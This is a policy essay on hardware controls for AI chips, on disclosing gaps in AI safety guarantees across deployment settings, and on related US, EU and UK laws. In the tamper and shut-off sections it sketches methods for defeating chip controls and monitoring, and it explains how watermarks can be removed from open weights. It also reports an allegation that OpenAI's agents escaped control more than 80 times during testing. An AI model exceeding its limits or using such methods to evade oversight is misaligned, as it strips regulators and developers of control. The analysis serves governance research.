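Ten percent is a realistic figure for the last column. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and Chinese manufacturers would be unlikely to add an American control. With that much leakage, the uncontrolled share never falls below 10%. Retirement lowers the uncontrolled share as old chips wear out. But owners may also sell old chips, and those without controls could become more valuable to buyers who want to avoid them.

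More importantly, the uncontrolled quantity doesn't shrink even as its percentage falls. If the installed base is 100 units on the start date, those 100 units are still uncontrolled three years later, when the total has reached 1,600. If a tenth of new capacity also escapes control, the uncontrolled quantity grows to 250 units.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. In the example above, 2,900 chips reached the EU's threshold in 100 days, so about one in 5,000 of the chips sold would be enough to reach it in that time. Running a dangerous open-weight model that someone else has trained takes even fewer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists large stockpiles of ordinary chips among the ways to get around the scheme.

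Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is less worried, arguing that controls can be effective without covering everything, as long as they cover new chips. He compares the transition to those for leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals, where governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated several years of overlap. The comparison works for harms that depend on the total, such as lead pollution, which falls substantially when most cars stop burning leaded petrol. But even if 94% of computing capacity carries a meter, a group that wants to train a forbidden model can use the other 6%.

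Controls on new chips would still be useful at the frontier. The largest AI data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the leading models need ever larger clusters of new chips, developers will struggle to train them on old ones. But better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for any given ability, so developers will be able to use old chips to train models that once needed the largest data centres.

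Other safeguards can cover some of the chips already installed. Epoch AI also found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors could visit these companies' data centres, and regulators could require the companies to check their customers. The remaining 29% is spread among many more owners, and a group planning a forbidden use would probably look for computing capacity there.

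### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

The owner of a chip can attack it in private for as long as they like. A well-funded group might briefly disturb the power supply so that a circuit skips a check, or work out a secret key from tiny changes in power use. A government laboratory can also rewire individual circuits with a beam of charged particles.

Ansari considers tamper-evident chips good enough for a treaty because the most sophisticated attacks are slow. A laboratory might unlock one chip with such an attack, but unlocking thousands would be impractical. Petrie's small blocks add to the work, because the attacker would have to alter thousands of places on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 per chip, so the protection has to make each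 one cost more than that to obtain and unlock.

Tamper evidence works well with random inspections. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and has secretly altered 5,000 of them. If inspectors examine 60 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the country had altered only ten chips, the inspectors would almost certainly miss them, but ten chips can't train a leading model. The calculation assumes that the inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine and that the country has declared all its chips.

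But tamper evidence is no help if nobody can examine the chip, as when a smuggler has hidden it. Export controls therefore need chips that resist an attack or disable themselves, which is a much harder standard to meet. In the FlexHEG design, opening the enclosure wipes the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign valid statements. Opening it could also blow microscopic fuses that destroy the AI chip.

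A government might also attack by hiding a flaw in the chip's design or manufacturing process. This is more dangerous than attacking single chips because it would affect every chip in a production run. Petrie proposes that auditors check the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design.

### When someone attacks the switch

A shut-off function creates a new target, which in Petrie's scheme is the authority's signing key. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy could permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. The authority couldn't switch existing chips to a new key after a theft, because they check licences against a matching key built into their circuits. To limit the damage, Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

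He also suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to issue a licence. Suppose five governments each hold a key and three must sign. A thief would need three keys, and three governments would have to refuse before the chips stopped. If all five had to sign, a thief would need five keys, but any one government could stop every chip by refusing. It could even do so by accident if it failed to respond, because a deadman's switch turns the chip off when no licence arrives.

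An attacker could also cut the connection between the chips and the authority. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. A 30-day licence would protect a hospital against a longer loss of connection than a three-day licence, but it would also let a thief use a stolen chip for up to 30 days. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so a thief who had to unplug the chip would need a new licence immediately. A hospital would also need one after a power cut, unless its emergency generators kept the chips running.

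Apart from the risk of sabotage, the rightful holder of the keys could misuse them. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shut-off political, because it would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over everyone else's computers. When Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged backdoors, the company could answer that its chips had no kill switch. If they had one, Nvidia would have to argue that the US government would never abuse it, and buyers in Beijing or Brussels would have little reason to rely on that assurance. Some buyers would switch to chips without the control, so a larger share of chips would be uncontrolled.

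Petrie and colleagues try to meet this objection by making FlexHEG entirely open to inspection and letting a group of governments set the rules. They also keep the part that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government able to verify how chips are used might allow exports to more countries, which could also benefit buyers. These are real advantages for a country that would otherwise get no chips, but they are much less attractive to one that can already buy chips without restrictions.

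### Should the rules wait for the hardware?

Ansari argues that lawmakers shouldn't pass rules that assume unfinished mechanisms already exist, because nobody could enforce them and regulators would lose credibility. Governments should pay for the research first. Waiting also makes technical sense, because a flaw built into a chip's circuits may be impossible to repair after millions of chips have been sold.

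Gomes thinks the main obstacle is getting manufacturers to adopt the controls, rather than the technology. If he is right, research alone will produce designs that nobody builds. O'Gara and colleagues point out that hardware changes take so long that researchers can't wait until a government needs them. Delay is also a problem because the installed base keeps growing. At the current rate it doubles every nine months, so it would reach four times its present size over 18 months of development and about 40 times over four years.

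Metering could develop partly through the market. Customers already pay for hardware that protects their data and proves which program is running, and Petrie and colleagues expect this demand to produce several of the parts that FlexHEG needs. A cloud company might also want a trustworthy meter to prove that it had stayed below a reporting threshold. Shut-off almost certainly needs a law or a treaty, because hardly any customer would pay extra for a chip that a foreign government could switch off.

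The two positions conflict only if a law must impose the final duty at once. A legislature could fund prototypes now, pay independent laboratories to attack them, and require the control in new chips from a date that depends on the results. This would be a cautious form of technology-forcing law, which sets a standard that industry can't yet meet. Until the requirement takes effect, the legislature could regulate large training runs through cloud records and inspections. In the United States, a shut-off requirement would need separate legislation, because a clause in the Chip Security Act bars reading it as requiring a kill switch.

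## Disclosing a weaker guarantee

When a promised control can't work in some setting, the company that promised it can at least say so, but safety claims often leave this out. For example, a developer writes that it monitors its model for misuse, which is true on its own website, and readers assume it also monitors copies on a military network or an unknown user's computer.

Some companies already disclose such differences for a single control. Anthropic's list of Covered Models, for example, shows customers which models normally require stored prompts. OpenAI has given much less detail about its claim to "independently verify" that the military respects its red lines.

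### What a reader needs to know

In a useful statement, the company explains which control is missing, where, and why. It describes the level of guarantee that remains and the compensating measure it has added. It also says how much risk is left, who accepted it, and when they will review it.

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, advertises, "We monitor Heron, our AI model, for cyberattacks and suspend offenders within 24 hours." It offers Heron on its own service, through a cloud company with zero data retention (ZDR), and on a defence ministry's air-gapped network. A year after launch, it also publishes the weights. Outside testers run 20 mock hacking campaigns in each setting they can reach, splitting each campaign into requests that each look harmless. Larkfield's disclosure might then look like this.

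| | Own service | Cloud with ZDR | Air-gapped network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing control | None | Search across requests; human review | All monitoring and suspension by Larkfield | All monitoring and suspension |
| Reason | Does not apply | Nobody stores the text | No outside connection | Nobody can reach private copies |
| Guarantee that remains | Detection | Prevention, but only of requests the classifier recognises | Promise, by the ministry | Promise, through the licence |
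| Compensating measure | None | Customers must monitor their own staff | The ministry's inspector reads the logs every three months | Defenders get the model four months early |
| Risk left over | Missed 3 of 20 campaigns | Missed 14 of 20 | Unknown, because the ministry allowed no test | Missed 20 of 20 |
| Who accepted it | Head of safety | Head of safety | Larkfield's board and the ministry | Larkfield's board |
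| Next review | In six months | In six months, or when customers can run the search themselves | With each new version | Before the next release |

The reason for a weaker guarantee shows readers whether to expect an improvement. Larkfield could close much of the ZDR gap with monitoring that runs in the customer's own storage, but it can never monitor the downloaded copies. "Unknown" is also a legitimate answer, and a ministry's lawmakers might find it the most useful entry in the table.

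The statement should cover even the setting where every control works, because Larkfield's monitoring still missed 3 of 20 campaigns (15%) there, as the first column shows. With so few tests, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so Larkfield should publish the number of tests as well as the percentage.

Naming who accepted a risk shows whom to question later, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. The ministry can accept the risk that its own staff will misuse Heron, but a criminal might also use a downloaded copy to attack a hospital that was never asked to accept the risk of an attack.

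The columns also affect one another. Once Larkfield publishes Heron's weights, a hacker can download a copy instead of risking detection on a hosted service, and monitoring the service will mostly catch people who can't run the model themselves. Larkfield would have to revise the first column on the day it released the weights, so events like this need to trigger reviews in addition to the scheduled ones.

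### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires each of them to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

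A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk.

If Larkfield is large enough for the law to apply, it still doesn't have to say which safeguards work in which setting. A framework that says it uses "classifiers, monitoring and account suspensions" would probably comply. If Larkfield started to offer Heron through the ZDR cloud six months after launch, it would have no new model to report on. Arguably, even publishing Heron's weights a year later wouldn't require a new report, because customers would already have been using the same model. The law does require the framework to cover protecting weights from theft, but only "unreleased" weights.

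The air-gapped network is even less visible if the customer is the US military. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. This comes closer to Larkfield's problem, because its advertisement implies that it monitors every use of Heron. But the ban has limits:

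- A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A claim about ordinary cyberattacks might fall outside the ban.
- The ban doesn't cover a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.
- Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

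Legislators added the good-faith exception late and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

An employee may be more likely than the published documents to reveal the gap. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company. An engineer who knows that the ZDR cloud misses 14 of 20 campaigns could report that a framework is misleading, if the danger is serious enough or the framework breaks the law.

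New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ban on false statements as California's law, with the same exception, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

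The Act also requires large developers to file a "disclosure statement", which covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts but has no section on safeguards.

New York could still fix this without a new law. The Act creates an office within the state's financial regulator and lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could propose a rule requiring a statement like Larkfield's, with one column for each way of supplying the model.

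The office may not have the staff to check such statements. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal in November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

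### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to write a framework and a model report for models with systemic risk. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces risk in general, and the model report justifies the release of a particular model.

In its model report, the company must describe the versions of the model it supplies, including differences in their risks and safeguards. It must also describe the safeguards' limitations and the conditions under which its argument for releasing the model would no longer hold. If a material change in how people use the model undermines that argument, the company must update the report.

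Larkfield would therefore have to explain that the open weights come without monitoring. Its duty is less clear for the ZDR cloud, because Larkfield could argue that it supplies the same version there and only stores less data. But it would still have to list the limitations of its monitoring, including the obvious one that it lacks stored text.

These reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and the Code requires one only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A hospital choosing between Larkfield's service and the ZDR cloud might never see the comparison. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes,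 so it doesn't cover the ministry's network.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

General consumer law covers companies of any size and risks of any kind. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably about something that would affect their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, so good faith is no defence, although it can excuse a false statement under SB 53.

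The FTC's case against Zoom, the video-call company, is an example involving a technical guarantee. Zoom had told users since at least 2016 that it protected their meetings with end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants hold the keys. In November 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom stored keys on its own servers and could have used them to access the meetings. According to the FTC, the claim was true only for Connecter, a product that ran on customers' own servers.

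Larkfield's advertisement has the same flaw. It describes one setting accurately, and a reasonable customer would take it to describe them all.

Zoom settled without paying a fine, but it had to stop misrepresenting its security, set up a security programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did nothing for the users Zoom had misled. Deception law also works mainly after the event and depends on what a company chose to claim. If Larkfield had never mentioned monitoring, the FTC would have had a much weaker case, even with the same gap.

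In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face under similar laws, those on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves out or removes them while it trains and experiments. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, which the complaint calls misleading.

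No court has yet decided whether any of this is true. But the allegation concerns a setting missing from Larkfield's table, the developer's own laboratory. Testers often need a model without its safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, so a complete statement would have a fifth column for what contains the model during those tests.

The table summarises whether each duty would bring Larkfield's gaps to light.

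| Duty | Cloud with ZDR | US military network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if Larkfield claims too much | Very unlikely | Partly, if the release requires a new report |
| RAISE Act | As in California, unless New York adds a rule | Very unlikely | As in California, unless New York adds a rule |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, but to the AI Office | No | Yes, but to the AI Office |
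| Deception law | Only if Larkfield claims too much | Unlikely, since the customer knows | Only if Larkfield claims too much |

### How Anthropic rewrote its security commitments

A developer that can't keep a promise can also change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework since 2023, is a good case to study because the company publishes a changelog with every version.

Much of the policy concerns the theft of model weights. Anthropic refers to a scale from a 2024 RAND report, with five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on who is trying to steal the weights.

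| Level | Attackers that the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who try their luck |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

RAND recommended steps for reaching SL5 such as training models on completely isolated networks, physically limiting how fast data can leave them, and developing hardware that lets a model answer requests without exposing its weights. RAND found that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

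ASL-3, one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, is a set of safeguards aimed mainly at people with modest skills and resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model, it narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded any insider who was sophisticated or compromised by a state.

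The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still gives the reason. The danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely to cause than a theft. Few employees could have stolen the weights, so Anthropic judged that they added little to the risk.

This may well be right, but it is an argument that Anthropic didn't need the protection. Anthropic doesn't say in the changelog entry whether it could have provided it, which is an obvious question given the timing. The label is also a problem, because someone who had read the older policy and then heard that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 would have expected protection against more kinds of insider than the company was now promising.

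The second revision, Version 3.0, went much further in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

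Readers can now see the gap in a single table row, which covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The recommendation for the industry is security roughly at SL4, while Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the US political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would find the highest requirements very hard to meet. It illustrated the last reason with RAND's finding on SL5. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

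RAND's finding doesn't quite explain the change, though. A company can always keep a promise not to deploy a model without certain safeguards by not deploying it. Anthropic could have kept its promise without SL5, but it might have had to stop while its competitors continued. Anthropic argues that this could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a serious argument about competition, but it is separate from RAND's claim about what engineers can build.

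Anthropic's commitment became weaker, but its disclosure improved. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which sets out its safeguards, the remaining risk and whether it thinks it meets its own recommendations for the industry. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and an independent trust must also approve it if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what other developers are doing. These requirements cover most of the eight questions, but the policy doesn't require an answer for each deployment setting.

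Some weaknesses remain. Anthropic generally reports changes to its safeguards in the next Risk Report, so a safeguard could lapse for several months before the public learns of it. The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. A review requested by the trust may be private. Anthropic also grades itself on its new public safety goals, and it says only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering them on the grounds that it can't reach them.

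Still, the 2026 revision was announced and explained. A company narrows a guarantee quietly when it keeps the public promise but changes the definition of a term in it. Larkfield could do this by leaving its advertisement unchanged and adding a line to its terms that defines "Heron" as the version on its own service. The May 2025 revision falls between these cases, because Anthropic recorded and explained the change but kept the name ASL-3 for a weaker standard.

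SB 53 makes undisclosed changes riskier. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the developer initially decides which changes are material, and it needn't specify in the justification which protection users have lost. Anthropic keeps the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses for its legal duties separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the 30-day rule may not cover every change to the policy.

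### Three objections to disclosure

A list of missing safeguards could help attackers, depending on how detailed it is. A hacker who read Larkfield's table would learn that the ZDR cloud misses most campaigns and might steal credentials from a customer there. Cloud companies advertise ZDR, and anyone can see that a model's weights are public, so naming those gaps reveals little. The score at which a classifier blocks a request, or the type of campaign that got through, would be much more useful to an attacker.

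Larkfield could therefore publish the level of guarantee and give regulators the test results. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already allow something similar. A developer may redact its published documents to protect security or trade secrets if it keeps the full text for five years and describes what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

This works only if the regulator can use what it receives and keep it safe. Neither state guarantees that such a statement would stay confidential. Both exempt incident reports and assessments of a developer's internal use of its models from their public records laws, and California also exempts employees' reports, but Larkfield's table doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Sharing the table with other states would add another risk of leaks, although *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan,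 2026) suggests that states could use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Customers are harder to accommodate. A bank on the ZDR cloud needs to know about the 14 missed campaigns to protect itself, but if Larkfield tells 500 banks, it should assume that attackers will also find out.

A second objection is that disclosure puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A buyer who reads Larkfield's "missed 14 of 20" may choose a rival that discloses nothing, whose monitoring could be worse. A lawyer can also quote the figure in court. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

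A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, raises a related concern that the ban on misleading statements makes silence the safest course for a company, because any remark about catastrophic risk might turn out to be misleading. The good-faith exception reduces this fear, and large developers can't stay entirely silent because they have to publish a framework. But they can keep the framework vague, and they have more reason to do so because the state can also penalise them for failing to follow it. Saying too little is also risky, since the same complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details.

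A standard format would make disclosures easier to compare. If every developer had to complete the same table and use the same kind of test, a rival would also have to publish its own figure. The tests are the difficult part, because a company that chooses 20 easy campaigns will score better than one that chooses 20 hard ones. Someone independent therefore has to design the tests and replace them as attackers change their methods.

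The law could also protect companies that give prompt notice. For example, if Larkfield reported a gap within 14 days of discovering it, the state could agree not to use the report as grounds for a penalty. Larkfield would remain liable for any harm and for any false statement in the report. It would have one less reason to keep quiet, but other states could still penalize it, customers could still leave, and victims could still sue. The deadline would also give Larkfield a reason to claim a later discovery date, since it knows better than anyone when its engineers first noticed the gap. A regulator would need to see the engineers' messages and test records to check the date.

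The third objection is that nobody will read a full statement. If Larkfield makes 12 safety promises and supplies Heron in four settings, the statement would have 48 entries, each with answers to several questions. Most readers would give up, and Larkfield could hide an important gap among the trivial ones.

Larkfield could shorten the statement by publishing only the exceptions. If 39 of the 48 entries match what it promised, readers need to see the other nine. It could also put the most important exception beside the promise in its advertisement, for customers who read nothing else: "We monitor Heron for cyberattacks on our own service. We can't do this for copies that customers run themselves."

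Short labels lose information, though. "Detection" can describe monitoring that catches 17 of 20 campaigns or monitoring that catches 6, and a company under pressure will choose the most flattering label it can defend. Ordinary users probably won't study the figures behind the label. The readers who matter most are those with the time and power to respond, such as a bank's security team, an insurer, a journalist or a regulator. Unless one of them compares the statement with what the company actually runs, the company will soon learn that it can fill in the statement carelessly.

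## Laws that excuse, delay or accept a substitute

A company that can't carry out a required control is still breaking the rule, even if it admits this openly. Legislators can allow for this when they write the rule. The EU requires companies to mark AI-generated content, but the marks need only be as good as technology allows. The UK Parliament created a power to order the scanning of private messages, and ministers promised that nobody would use it until suitable technology existed. Companies that run the North American power grid can apply for an exception from a security rule if they protect the equipment in another way.

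### Marking AI output in the EU

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the limits of each type of content and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The feasibility clause covers only the quality of the mark, so a provider that can't make a robust mark still has to apply the best one it can.

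Systems that went on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the AI Act, gave the older systems those four extra months. The EU published it on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), nine days before the duty took effect.

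Images are fairly easy to mark. A provider can attach signed metadata, which acts as a label, to the file and can also hide a watermark in the picture by slightly changing millions of pixels. The label disappears if someone takes a screenshot, but the watermark may survive. Text copied into an email has no label and has far fewer places to hide a watermark.

One common method marks text while the model is choosing its words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, with a different division for each word, and the software nudges the model towards green. People don't know the division, so about half of their words are green by chance. Suppose the nudge raises the model's share to three-quarters. In a text of *n* words, the average gap between the model's green count and a person's, measured in standard deviations, is

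(0.75*n* − 0.5*n*) / (0.5√*n*) = √*n* / 2

so the mark becomes clearer as the text gets longer. The table shows how often a person would reach the model's average count by chance.

| Length of text | Green words from the model, on average | Chance that a person's text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 16 words | 12 | 1 in 26 |
| 64 words | 48 | About 1 in 26,000 |
| 100 words | 75 | About 1 in 3.5 million |

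A website that used the 12-word threshold on a million 16-word posts by people would wrongly label about 38,000 of them as AI. A stronger nudge toward green words would reduce these errors but make the model's writing worse. A nudge can't work when only one word is correct. For example, a model that has to name the capital of France can't replace "Paris" with another word.

Users of an open-weight model can switch off its watermarking software, however long the text is. A developer can instead train the watermark, a preference for certain words, into the weights, but further training on ordinary text tends to remove it.

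On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for meeting these duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Independent experts drew it up, as Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes. Their first draft, from December 2025, started from the view that no single technique is good enough. It asked providers to:

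- combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark;
- keep fingerprints or logs of the output where those two fall short, as they do with short text;
- build marks into open weights before release;
- offer the public a free detector.

Logs would let a provider check whether its system wrote a particular sentence. But a provider can't keep logs for customers to whom it has promised zero data retention, so a technique that makes marking feasible for one customer may be unavailable for another.

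In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance. The code could also influence what counts as feasible. If ten large providers adopt a technique from it, an eleventh will struggle to convince a regulator that the technique can't be implemented. A technique that no large provider adopts, however, is unlikely to look like the generally acknowledged state of the art.

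The provider makes the first judgement about feasibility, without needing approval. A regulator can later disagree and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The provider doesn't have to announce that it has relied on the clause, so a newspaper that finds no mark in a short letter can't tell whether a person wrote it, the provider couldn't mark it reliably, or someone removed the mark.

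### California's licence terms

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires hidden marks in images, video and audio made by generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It doesn't cover text, which avoids the problem of marking short passages. The marks must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but only as far as is technically feasible. The legislature passed the law in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026.

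The law deals with copies outside the provider's control through licences. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

A licence term that requires users to keep a watermark should work reasonably well for a design company that runs a licensed image generator on its own servers, because the provider knows who the company is and the company could lose business if it broke the term. It works badly for open weights, where the provider has only the user's promise to comply. Some popular licences, such as the MIT licence, don't require users to keep a watermark.

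The 96 hours also start only when the provider learns of the change, so a provider that never checks its licensees may never have to revoke a licence. Requiring providers to test a sample of licensees each year would remove this advantage. From January 2027, the law will also bar websites that host downloadable generative systems from knowingly offering ones that don't make the required marks.

### A power the UK held back

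Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so software that looks for child sexual abuse material would probably have to check images on the user's phone before they are encrypted. Critics argue that such software would weaken everyone's privacy and that a government could later use it to search for other things. WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather stop serving the UK than weaken their encryption.

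Section 121 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom can also order a service to use its "best endeavours to develop or source technology" for this purpose. A similar power over terrorist content covers only public posts.

In September 2023, shortly before Parliament passed the bill, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where it was technically feasible, and that it couldn't require a technology that didn't yet meet the standards. Section 121 doesn't contain his words about feasibility. Ofcom's *Consultation* explains that Ofcom must instead consider a notice necessary and proportionate, and that Ofcom or someone it appoints must accredit the tool against minimum standards of accuracy set by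 the government.

Setting a standard of accuracy takes a judgment about privacy as well as engineering. Suppose a service carries 100 million photos a day, of which 1,000 are illegal, and a tool catches 90% of the illegal photos and wrongly flags one innocent photo in 100,000. Each day the tool finds 900 illegal photos and flags about 1,000 innocent ones, some of them probably family pictures of children. Engineers can measure these error rates, but they can't decide whether finding 900 illegal photos justifies having strangers look at 1,000 private ones. Parliament had the government set the standard, which left that decision to people whom voters can remove.

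The standards took almost three years. Ofcom's consultation on them closed in March 2025. In February 2026 Ofcom told Parliament that it had issued no notices and that the system wasn't yet operational because the standards were missing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report* (2026). On 8 May it published guidance on how it would use the power, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026), and sent the government its advice on accuracy. The UK government published the standards on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

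These standards alone don't make scanning feasible. A tool must still be accredited, and Ofcom must then obtain a skilled person's report, send the service a warning notice and consider the matters listed in the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A service may use human moderators alongside the tool.

Ofcom recommended accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An auditor can check whether the developer tested its tool properly, but this is weaker evidence than an independent test. Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses* also records a concern that a tool may work less well on older phones with less memory or processing power. The risk is greater if the developer can't test the tool on the service that will use it. An accredited tool could therefore still fail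 on users' phones.

The delay spared services from installing a tool before anyone had defined how accurate it must be. But it also meant that for almost three years the power did nothing for abused children, and companies couldn't tell whether an order would ever come. The power to order "best endeavours" adds to the uncertainty, because Ofcom could use it when no adequate tool exists. A service that tried hard and failed would have complied, but would still have had to pay for the attempt.

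### Exceptions on the power grid

Power companies expect much of their equipment to last for decades, and they installed some of it before hacking was a concern. A substation controller, for example, may have no way to lock out someone who keeps guessing the password. In 2008 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved cybersecurity standards for the grid, some of which applied only "where technically feasible". The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the standards, then created a procedure for companies that wanted to use this exception.

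NERC's *Appendix 4D to the Rules of Procedure* (2016) sets out the steps:

1. The company identifies the equipment, the rule and the reason it can't comply, and proposes compensating measures. A senior manager signs the request.
2. One of NERC's regional bodies reviews the request, normally within 60 days, and may inspect the equipment. The company has to prove its case.
3. If the regional body refuses, the company usually has two to three months to comply before it risks a penalty.
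4. If the regional body agrees, the company must carry out the compensating measures, and auditors can check them. A company that neglects them is in breach of the original rule.
5. If the facts change materially, the company has 60 days to justify the exception again or confirm that it now complies.

The compensating measures must achieve "at least a comparable level of security". In its *Order on Compliance Filing* (2010), FERC said such an exception "forms an alternative obligation". The company must also specify what it means by "cannot"; the accepted grounds include technical impossibility, too short a deadline, conflict with another law, danger to safety, and a cost far greater than the benefit.

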